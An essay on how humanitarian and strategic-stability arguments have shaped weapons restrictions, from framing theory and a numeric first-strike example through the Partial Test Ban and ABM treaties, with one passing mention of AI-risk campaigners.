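# Humanitarian and strategic-stability framing in campaigns to restrict dangerous technologies

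## The two framings and the agreements at issue

Humanitarian framing and strategic-stability framing are two ways of arguing that governments should restrict a dangerous technology. Campaigners who use humanitarian framing point to the technology's harm to people, such as injury, suffering, indiscriminate killing and loss of dignity. Those who use strategic-stability framing point to its effect on relations between armed states, above all the danger that it gives one of them a reason to strike first or to build more weapons. People have made both arguments about nuclear weapons, poison gas and, more recently, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Those who warn that AI could cause death or loss of human control on a very large scale now face the same choice.

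### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described four functions of frames, which are defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgement and recommending a remedy, though a single text need not include all four.

His main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain rescue of 200 people to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the same programme, now worded as the certain death of 400.

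Arguments about weapons are framing in a looser sense. The two versions of the disease problem differed only in wording, whereas a survivor's account of burns and an analyst's account of missile vulnerability contain different facts and lead to different policies. Another of Entman's examples, from survey research on AIDS, is closer to the weapons case. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations were real, and the wording affected which one people thought about when they answered.

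Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, who bring frames of their own. A count of humanitarian phrases in diplomats' speeches is therefore evidence of how the diplomats framed the issue, but not of whether they changed their listeners' minds.

### One weapon, two descriptions

In November 2026 Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, told diplomats at the UN in New York how her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child had begged for water until they died (*'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, UN News, republished by allAfrica, 2026). She urged the diplomats not to rest until every nuclear weapon was gone.

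In June 1990, American and Soviet leaders had described the same kind of weapon very differently. In their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), which the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library publishes, they undertook to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and give priority to "highly survivable systems", but they did not describe any injuries.

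A missile that carries ten warheads in a fixed silo is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads. The missile's owner knows this and, in a crisis, may want to fire it before losing it. If the owner spreads the warheads over more launchers or hides them in submarines, both sides have less reason to strike first.

The two descriptions differ on the remedy as well as the problem. Thurlow objects to what the bomb does to a human body and wants to abolish it. The negotiators of 1990 worried about the pressure to shoot first, and their remedy included keeping some nuclear weapons and protecting them better. Someone concerned with stability may welcome a missile submarine that is hard to find, while someone concerned with human suffering has no reason to prefer it to a missile in a silo.

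Careful writers use "strategic stability" in a fairly exact sense. The chapter *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) starts from a definition that goes back to remarks by Edward Warner, an American defence official. It combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Governments often use the phrase more loosely, for the absence of any war between nuclear powers or even for good relations in general. The narrow sense is more useful for judging arguments because one can ask whether a particular weapon rewards the side that moves first.

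The humanitarian argument has become a distinct school, humanitarian disarmament, whose members seek to prohibit weapons because of the harm they do. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its concern for the security and well-being of people rather than of states. *What makes this culture of humanitarian disarmament distinctive* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) places strategic stability and deterrence among the older traditions and identifies the humanitarian one with the question "What does a weapon do to people, communities, and human security?" The school took shape with the 1997 landmine ban, and Docherty's *Completing the Package* also credits it with the later bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

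### Deterrence, arms control and disarmament

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. By 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces, the accepted test of stability was whether each could suffer a large-scale nuclear attack and still answer with an overwhelmingly destructive one, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*.

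By this reasoning, missile defences can make war more likely, even though they exist to protect people. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck, so a government with such a defence might be more willing to strike first. Nazarkin (2024) recounts that Soviet negotiators made this argument about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

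Possessor states are those that have the weapon in question or are developing it. The nine nuclear possessors are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine have stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. So have the countries under American nuclear protection, which are the NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty, But 9 Nuclear-Armed States*, 2026). Most of these allies own no nuclear weapons, yet they have tended to side with the states that do. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations, and it voted against the treaty (Gibbons, *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 2017).

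In *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, Müller and Wunderlich (2020) point out that governments which defend deterrence agree that nuclear explosions would cause a humanitarian disaster. These governments trust the threat of retaliation to prevent one. Supporters of a ban put the chance of eventual use above zero, and Müller and Wunderlich themselves think that good luck was a major factor in the record of non-use so far. Testimony about burns and radiation sickness does not settle who is right about the probability, because a believer in deterrence can accept it all and conclude that the threat is frightening enough to work.

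The two camps also tend to want different things from negotiators. Arms control manages weapons through ceilings, inspections, limits on testing or hotlines between capitals, while disarmament removes them. The 1991 START treaty is a clear example of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut some categories of long-range nuclear arms by up to half, and in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* on the treaty, they said they had designed the cuts "to make a first strike less plausible". Both governments intended to keep thousands of warheads, and did. Some lawyers and diplomats call all of this disarmament, but the narrower sense distinguishes two aims that campaigners and governments often confuse.

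### Eight agreements

The arguments above have left their mark on eight agreements in particular.

| Agreement | What it does | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Prohibits the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons | Use only; states could keep stocks |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Testing only; underground tests stayed legal |
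| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT (1968) | Bars all but five recognised nuclear-weapon states from acquiring the bomb and commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament | The five keep their arsenals in the meantime |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Limited American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002 | Arms control |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW (1980) | Provides a framework for separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, and a forum for talks on autonomous weapons | Mostly rules on use |
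| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Prohibits making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks | Disarmament |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Prohibits anti-personnel landmines and requires clearance and help for victims | Disarmament |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or TPNW (2017) | Prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | Disarmament, binding only on its parties |

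The division between arms control and disarmament does not always match the division between stability and humanitarian framing. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, Docherty (2010) compared the preambles and negotiating histories of three treaties and classed the Chemical Weapons Convention as a security treaty, despite its sweeping prohibitions. She classed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as a hybrid and the Mine Ban Treaty as humanitarian, but acknowledged that the lines between these categories blur.

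"Security" in her scheme also covers more than stability. The major powers backed the chemical ban largely for security reasons that had little to do with first strikes. They no longer needed their own chemical weapons and feared that other countries would acquire them.

### Who can block

The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision, and its parties include major military powers. In the 1970s, some governments wanted outright bans on landmines and incendiary weapons, and the major powers used the consensus rule to stop them, as Docherty relates. The same thing happened in 1996, even though forty states had endorsed a complete ban on landmines by the end of a CCW review conference. Governments that wanted a ban then left the forum and finished the Mine Ban Treaty in less than two years.

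Autonomous weapons are the current example. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, called on the CCW's members to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026). At their conference in November 2026, the CCW's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's headline also blames the United States, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

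Who takes part matters as much as the decision rule, however, because consensus is no obstacle when the opponents are absent. The TPNW's members closed their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by adopting a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The parties to the NPT, who include five nuclear powers, had just failed to agree on an outcome at a third review conference in a row.

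Campaigners therefore have to choose between negotiating with the states that have the weapon, which risks a weak treaty or none, and negotiating a stronger treaty that doesn't bind those states. Müller and Wunderlich describe supporters of the nuclear ban as deliberately choosing to negotiate without the nuclear powers after 2015, giving up compromises that might have brought them in. A treaty's strong wording is thus poor evidence of persuasion, because the states hardest to persuade may not have taken part in the negotiations.

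### Audiences and outcomes

Whether a framing succeeded depends on whom it had to persuade. Four audiences matter here: the general public, campaign groups, states without the weapon, and the governments and militaries of states that possess it. An argument that recruits volunteers may not persuade a defence ministry, and a paper on missile survivability is unlikely to draw many people to a demonstration.

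It depends as well on which result one counts. A campaign can succeed or fail on each of these separately:

- Agenda: do governments take the subject up at all?
- Treaty text: what do the agreed rules forbid, and with what exceptions?
- Membership: which states join, and are there possessors among them?
- Behaviour: do states build, keep or use the weapon differently? Non-members count too. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but Gibbons sees the influence of the ban in its later policy.
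- Durability: does the rule hold when its members feel threatened? Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security.

The nuclear ban shows why a single verdict is not enough. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and by late 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. Over the same period, no nuclear-armed state joined, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that he expected the total to grow.

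Campaigns seldom keep to one framing, so most comparisons of the two are comparisons of emphasis. The campaign behind the TPNW set out to avoid the language of national security, but the treaty's members called nuclear weapons a threat to "the security of every state" in their 2026 declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Harvard's clinic, which interviewed fourteen campaigners for its guide, advises campaigners to combine the two framings deliberately. It warns that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers or the public, and suggests adding that limits on arms reduce the risk of escalation. Humanitarian language also appears in agreements framed around security. Müller and Wunderlich find it in the preamble to the NPT, which predates the ban by half a century.

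A treaty that follows a campaign does not prove that the framing produced it. Gibbons, who interviewed many of the people involved, credits the nuclear ban to "the successful framing of the weapons as a humanitarian issue". In the same article, though, she describes 113 governments channelling their frustration over slow disarmament into the 2016 resolution that started the talks. Norway's money, failed NPT conferences and a procedure without vetoes were also factors. With landmines, the change of argument and the move out of the CCW came close together, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

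The causation may even run in reverse. Governments most easily give up weapons they no longer need, and campaigners have reason to choose campaigns they can win. Survey experiments avoid part of this problem by assigning the wording at random, but they measure opinion, usually minutes after people have read a paragraph, and researchers can't randomly assign framings to treaty conferences.

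## Theory: how each framing is expected to change policy

Researchers disagree about why governments accept restrictions on weapons. In the humanitarian account, campaigners publicise injuries until governments find the weapon embarrassing to own. In the stability account, rival governments accept a limit because each is safer when neither gains by striking first. Sceptics of both accounts think governments mostly give up weapons they have little use for, whatever anyone argues.

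### From injuries to a ban

Price (1998) argued in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a study of the campaign against landmines, that activists can teach governments what their own security interests are. He called this a hard case because most earlier research on activists' influence had dealt with subjects other than security.

A humanitarian campaign starts with documented bodily harm. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that international campaigns do especially well when they concern injuries to vulnerable or innocent people and the chain of events from cause to injury is short. The chain is very short for a landmine, which a soldier buries and a farmer steps on, and much longer for a missile defence that makes an enemy nervous in a crisis. But harm can't fully explain which weapons governments restrict, because they singled out poison gas even though it is not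 clearly crueller than fire or shrapnel.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) drew together the research on campaigns to restrict dangerous technologies and concluded that an effective message is simple, concrete and emotional. Opponents of incendiary weapons, for example, presented them as weapons that burned Vietnamese children.

A message also works better if it fits what the audience already believes. Grafting, a term that Rosert and Sauer take from Price, means tying a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Opponents of cluster munitions called them "de facto landmines", because unexploded bomblets lie in the ground and injure people long after a war. Anyone who accepted the ban on landmines then had to explain why cluster munitions were different.

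The link is seldom obvious, and campaigners can pick the wrong one. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision, because many societies approve of male circumcision. They did better once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

Few campaigns get far without the support of gatekeepers, the large, well-connected organisations whose choices determine which causes others take seriously. In humanitarian arms control these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Rosert and Sauer cite a 2011 finding by the political scientist Charli Carpenter that negotiations followed when the two organisations took up small arms, but not on depleted uranium, which they neglected. This is only a correlation, and gatekeepers may pick causes they already expect to succeed, because they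 have limited staff and a reputation to protect.

Once gatekeepers support the campaign, campaigners can influence governments in two ways. Lobbying tries to change what officials believe, usually with expert evidence. Shaming threatens a government's reputation, and it can succeed even if officials still think the weapon is useful. If enough people condemn the weapon, it becomes stigmatized, and a government that owns or uses it loses some standing with allies, voters and other states. One sign of stigma is that governments begin to make excuses. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it was acknowledging that others expected it to give them up.

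The last step is the spread from state to state. Sikkink and Martha Finnemore described this as the life cycle of a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour. In the first stage, campaigners persuade a few governments. Once a critical mass has accepted the norm, other governments follow in a "cascade" because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

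Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it in the eight decades up to 1930, nearly all under pressure from movements at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, often without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted a norm. Support for a landmine ban reached that level in May 1997, with 60 states, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

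Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody could yet explain why norms tip or predict when they will, and they derived the one-third figure from norms that had succeeded. They also thought that some states were "critical", meaning that the norm could not achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. This distinction matters a great deal for nuclear weapons, because the TPNW has passed the one-third mark without any nuclear-armed state joining.

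Researchers who take campaigners seriously credit other factors as well as the message. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear abolition and found that money, strategic partnerships and a high degree of uncertainty about policy were also key. Borrie, Spies and Wan tested models of this kind against the making of the TPNW and identified limits in the models and questions that still need evidence.

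### From a first-strike advantage to a mutual limit

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is the standard statement of the stability account. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, summarises the book's three aims for arms control: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war breaks out. Only the third aim overlaps much with humanitarian concerns.

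Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies have common interests even in their military planning. Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that hardened cold warriors already accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate about some things. They were surprised to hear that the two countries should cooperate on weapons, where people assumed that any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Schelling recalls in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a former British defence minister told him how much the book had changed his thinking. The minister had known that enemies could share some interests, but had thought those interests could be separated from the conflict itself.

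Schelling called this danger "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose two governments both prefer peace, but whichever strikes first would do much better in a war. If one of them comes to think war is likely, it has a reason to strike first, because it expects the other side to attack if it doesn't. The other government notices the preparations and reasons the same way. According to Jervis, the theory rests on the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war. Governments can change that advantage by choosing different weapons.

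In a simple example of how much the choice of weapon matters, each side has 100 missiles in silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo has a 0.04 chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, so the attacker can expect to destroy 96 per cent of the silos it targets.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos targeted | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
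|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 96 | 80 | 4 |

With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has more than half of its own. A government that expected war would rather receive this attack than make it. If each missile carries ten warheads, with the same accuracy and the same number of missiles, the side that fires first ends up with 80 missiles and the other side with 4.

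The four surviving missiles carry forty warheads, enough to destroy forty cities, so even a successful attacker would be taking a terrible risk. No sensible government would start such a war outside a crisis. The numbers matter in a crisis, when leaders may believe that war is coming and that they can only choose whether to strike first or second. The example also leaves out submarines and bombers, which the victim could use to retaliate, and assumes that the victim waits for the warheads to land. A government with vulnerable silos might instead launch as soon as its radar showed an attack, and a false alarm could then start the war.

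Putting each warhead on its own missile solves the problem, but reducing the number of missiles does not. If each side kept only 50 ten-warhead missiles, an attacker could fire 10, destroy 48 and have 40 left against 2. If each side instead put its 1,000 warheads on 1,000 separate missiles, a full first strike would destroy 480 and leave the attacker with none against 520. Each side would then have much less reason to strike first, even with ten times as many missiles as before.

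Hidden missiles would be more dangerous after abolition than after partial cuts. If both sides gave up all their missiles and one secretly kept ten, the other would have no missiles to retaliate with. If both kept 100 single-warhead missiles and one secretly added ten, a full first strike would still leave the victim with about 47. This reasoning supports banning ten-warhead missiles and keeping single-warhead ones, at least until inspectors can be nearly certain of finding hidden weapons.

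The same numbers also affect arms-race stability. With ten warheads per missile, one new missile can threaten five new silos. A government that tries to protect its force by building more silos therefore falls further behind with each round, and its rival has an incentive to keep building missiles. With single-warhead missiles, two new missiles are needed to threaten one new silo, so building more missiles achieves little.

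In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005), Schelling applied this logic to weapons that can kill civilians but cannot hit the enemy's missiles. Such weapons are useful for retaliation but not for a disarming first strike. He wrote that these "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" because they give neither side an incentive to attack. He also questioned whether a ban on "dirty" bombs, which spread more radioactive fallout, would be wise, since fallout acts slowly and is more useful for punishing an attacker than for disarming a victim. The two framings therefore support opposite policies on these weapons.

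### Who has to be persuaded

The stability argument needs a smaller audience than the humanitarian one, because two governments and their military advisers can act on it without a public campaign. They do not have to like or trust each other. Schelling thought open distrust might even help, because it is hard to think clearly about a shared danger while pretending to be friends. Each side keeps to the limit because it expects the other to abandon the limit if it does. He thought the pause in nuclear testing at the time worked this way, although nobody had signed an agreement.

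He also hoped that military officers would accept the idea, since it treats limits on weapons as part of good defence planning. A campaigner who wants to stigmatise the weapon has little reason to expect their support. Scientists later took the stability argument to Moscow as well.

Schelling saw that the strategic-stability argument would be hard to explain. Judging whether a weapon makes war more or less likely takes careful analysis, on which experts disagree, and he thought it might be "next to impossible" to spread an understanding of it even within governments. During the test-ban talks there was almost no public discussion of whether further tests would make the balance more stable. The analysis also goes out of date quickly. For example, a satellite that gives reassuring warning of an attack may, a year later, be helping an attacker find targets. Humanitarian claims, such as that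 a weapon burns children, do not need to be revised when missile guidance improves.

Other critics doubt that the theory identifies the main cause of war. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity may have led governments into war, with 1939, when Britain had tried conciliation and failed to deter Germany. If the enemy is an aggressor, a government may want the enemy's missiles to be vulnerable, because the government's own threats will then be more believable.

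If neither superpower could gain from starting a nuclear war, an American threat to start one in defence of Western Europe would be hard to believe. Safety at the nuclear level may therefore encourage smaller wars. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis replies that leaders cannot count on a small war staying small. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes. An aggressor has to fear such accidents even when nobody plans to escalate. This seems a fair answer, but it relies on the loss of control that crisis stability is meant to prevent.

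### The case that framing decides little

Sceptics argue that policy depends on what the armed forces need. A government loses little by giving up a weapon that no longer wins battles or has a good substitute, and it can gain praise for its humanity by doing so, but it will find reasons to keep a valuable weapon. On this view, campaigners who choose winnable causes look more effective than they are. Sceptics often cite the preventive ban on blinding lasers, because few armies had much use for these weapons.

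A government may also support a ban because it would hurt other states more than its own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a school of thought according to which dangerous governments cause wars, and the purpose of arms control is to keep weapons technology from them while preserving a balance that favours states accepting the existing order. The major powers' support for the Chemical Weapons Convention fits this view fairly well, since they feared chemical weapons would spread.

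This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that governments banned it. A fair test needs evidence from before the campaign, such as whether armies were buying the weapon, training with it and using it in combat.

A weapon's usefulness depends partly on politics. A weapon that would lose a government its allies or its bases abroad is less useful than its explosive power suggests, and campaigners may have created that political risk. A general who reports that his army no longer needs a weapon may be describing the effect of stigma. Whether the stigma came before the army stopped needing the weapon therefore matters more than the armed forces' final judgement.

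New technologies are harder for the sceptics to classify because nobody knows how useful they will be. Krause counts uncertainty about policy among the conditions that help campaigners, who can then supply their own description of the problem. But military planners are reluctant to give up a technology before they know what it can do. Uncertainty could therefore put a new weapon on the agenda and still prevent a treaty.

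### What each account predicts

| | Humanitarian account | Stability account | Low-military-utility account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | States without the weapon first, then possessors as stigma grows | Rival possessors, together or not at all | States that do not need the weapon, including some possessors |
| Who complies? | Members and, to some extent, non-members | Members that can see their rivals complying | Any state with no use for the weapon, member or not |
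| What survives a security crisis? | Long-established norms, even when the weapon would be useful | Limits that leave neither side better off striking first | Rules on weapons that would not help in the crisis |

The accounts make different predictions about joining because they require the consent of different states. Stigma can begin with states that have nothing to give up, because their disapproval puts pressure on those that do. If membership grows for years but no possessor joins or changes its behaviour, the pressure is not working on the governments that matter most. In the stability account, the signatures of states without the weapon are nearly irrelevant because they don't change anybody's reason to strike first. The sceptics' account can be checked against the date a possessor joins, which should come after its forces have found a substitute, however intense the campaign was before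 then.

The accounts' predictions differ more clearly when a state breaks the rule than when it complies. A government that feels the stigma will tend to hide the violation, deny it or plead special circumstances. One that regards the rule as a bargain with a rival is more likely to claim that the rival cheated first. If the sceptics are right, violations should be most common where the weapon works best, for instance against an enemy that has no protection and cannot reply in kind. Compliance by a non-member supports the humanitarian account only if the weapon would still have been useful to that state.

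A security crisis is the hardest test for a humanitarian norm, because the weapon becomes more useful while the rule stays the same. Sceptics expect threatened states to leave the treaty or ignore it, and members far from the threat to stay. If that happens, believers in stigma can answer that the norm was not yet taken for granted, but they need to say beforehand which norms are. A stability agreement may instead survive a tense confrontation and then collapse in a quiet year, because one side has developed a technology that makes the old limits no longer worth keeping.

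Many outcomes fit more than one account. A country without nuclear weapons that signs a treaty against them may be acting on principle or giving up something it never wanted. Evidence that a government stopped using a weapon its own generals still valued would count heavily against the sceptics. It would support the humanitarian account in particular if the government was not seeking a rival's restraint in return.

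## Historical evidence: nuclear arms in the Cold War

The Cold War is a good test of these accounts because historians can now read some of what governments said privately about the campaigns. Opponents of nuclear testing in the 1950s warned about radioactive fallout in children's bones, while physicists who opposed missile defence in the 1960s warned that it could encourage a first strike. Protesters in the 1980s raised both humanitarian and strategic concerns. A treaty followed each campaign, though not always the one campaigners wanted.

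### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1954 Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one man's death. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents.

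Fallout also reached people far from the test sites. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that by 1959 strontium-90 was appearing in American wheat and milk. The body absorbs strontium-90 as if it were calcium, so it collects in children's bones and teeth. Theorists of humanitarian campaigns think this kind of harm is the most effective to campaign on.

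Thousands of scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing, according to EBSCO's *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing*. In St Louis, a committee of scientists and citizens collected more than 250,000 baby teeth and tested them for radioactivity. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement in which the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowned at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium that had begun the year before. Boyer notes, however, that opposition to testing weakened when relations with Moscow got worse.

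The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. In 2001 a government study tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

Records of closed meetings show that the protests worried American leaders. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States might lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it went on refining its weapons at the cost of "moral isolation". These remarks are better evidence of stigma than public speeches, since neither man was trying to impress an audience. But both were talking about their country's reputation and had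 not necessarily accepted the campaigners' view of the health risks.

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The test ban addressed the health danger of nuclear testing but did not restrain the arms race. Writers often attribute this to the campaign's focus on health, but the negotiating record points to a dispute over inspections. The American, British and Soviet governments had spent years trying to ban every test, including those underground. They failed because underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. American officials at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader,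 Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than two or three.

Public concern had once worked against a partial ban. When the head of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested in January 1959 that the United States propose a ban on atmospheric tests only, Dulles told him it was politically impossible, because he thought the talks would collapse and the world would blame the United States. Eisenhower nevertheless made a similar offer that April. The Soviet Union rejected it, but by 1963 neither side had a better option.

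Kennedy had other motives too. Burr and Montford give a central place to his fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and especially that China would. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments. The campaigner Norman Cousins, co-chairman of SANE, carried messages between them. According to an account on OpEdNews, he persuaded Khrushchev to trust Kennedy and helped write the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963.

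*Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), in The Appendix, goes too far in crediting the tooth survey with persuading Kennedy to sign. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim more modestly that it played a part in ratification. Kennedy did think the health argument would help with the public, and in a televised appeal for the treaty he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". He won over the military by accepting the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions on further testing and on better monitoring of the Soviet Union. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

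The treaty was a success for public health. The average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and together conducted about 70 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

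Testing continued underground. Boyer points out that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The moratorium of nearly three years lowered the earlier count, but testing clearly did not slow down. By the United Nations' count, three quarters of all Cold War test explosions took place underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests up to 2018, of which the two superpowers carried out 1,745. The physicist Bernard Feld said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

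The movement also collapsed. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in 1964, and the union disbanded. The St Louis committee later stopped collecting teeth and dissolved.

It is uncertain how much the framing contributed to this decline. Boyer also blames the calmer relations after the Cuban crisis, enthusiasm for nuclear power and the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which discouraged ordinary people from taking part. Still, people who had joined because of contaminated milk had less reason to stay once the milk was safe, and the campaign had given them no comparable reason to oppose underground tests in Nevada.

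### Scientists and missile defence

Specialists went on discussing the arms race after the public lost interest. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met privately at the Pugwash Conferences. In the 1960s the Americans used these meetings to argue against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. They said that an opponent's cheapest response to ABMs was to build more warheads, and that in a crisis ABMs would favour whichever side struck first.

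Many Soviet officials found the stability argument against missile defence perverse. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. His reply was humanitarian, because interceptors save lives that warheads would take. Yet within five years his government signed a treaty that left nearly all of both countries' cities undefended.

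*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) attributes this change to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a theory of how a problem works. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so leaders' expectations of one depended on abstract models built by a small group of Americans. Their ideas spread through the government in Washington and then to Moscow, and the 1972 ABM Treaty put them into practice. Adler describes the experts as several factions that agreed on enough to oppose the same rivals.

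The evidence on the Soviet side comes mainly from Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times had a crucial influence on Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, for example, was deeply sceptical of the case against ABMs in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further meetings with Americans. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the political leadership learned of their disagreement.

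The argument's influence on the leaders is harder to show. Very little evidence survives that scientists put it directly to Leonid Brezhnev or his colleagues. Soviet officials did endorse it in public and in talks with the Americans, but they may have borrowed the other side's language to make a deal easier. They could also have learned it from the American negotiators rather than from Pugwash.

Others explain the agreements by parity and cost. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a limit would no longer lock in an American lead. Brezhnev also wanted better relations with Washington and an agreement that would demonstrate them. Missile defence was expensive, and his technical advisers may already have concluded that it would not work, in which case he gave up very little by agreeing to limit it.

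Parity explains why both governments were ready to bargain around 1970, but not why they put their tightest limits on missile defences. Cost could explain that choice if Soviet leaders had lost faith in the technology, but the evidence on whether they had is unclear. The scientists therefore plausibly influenced what the two governments limited, but the case that they caused the negotiations is weaker.

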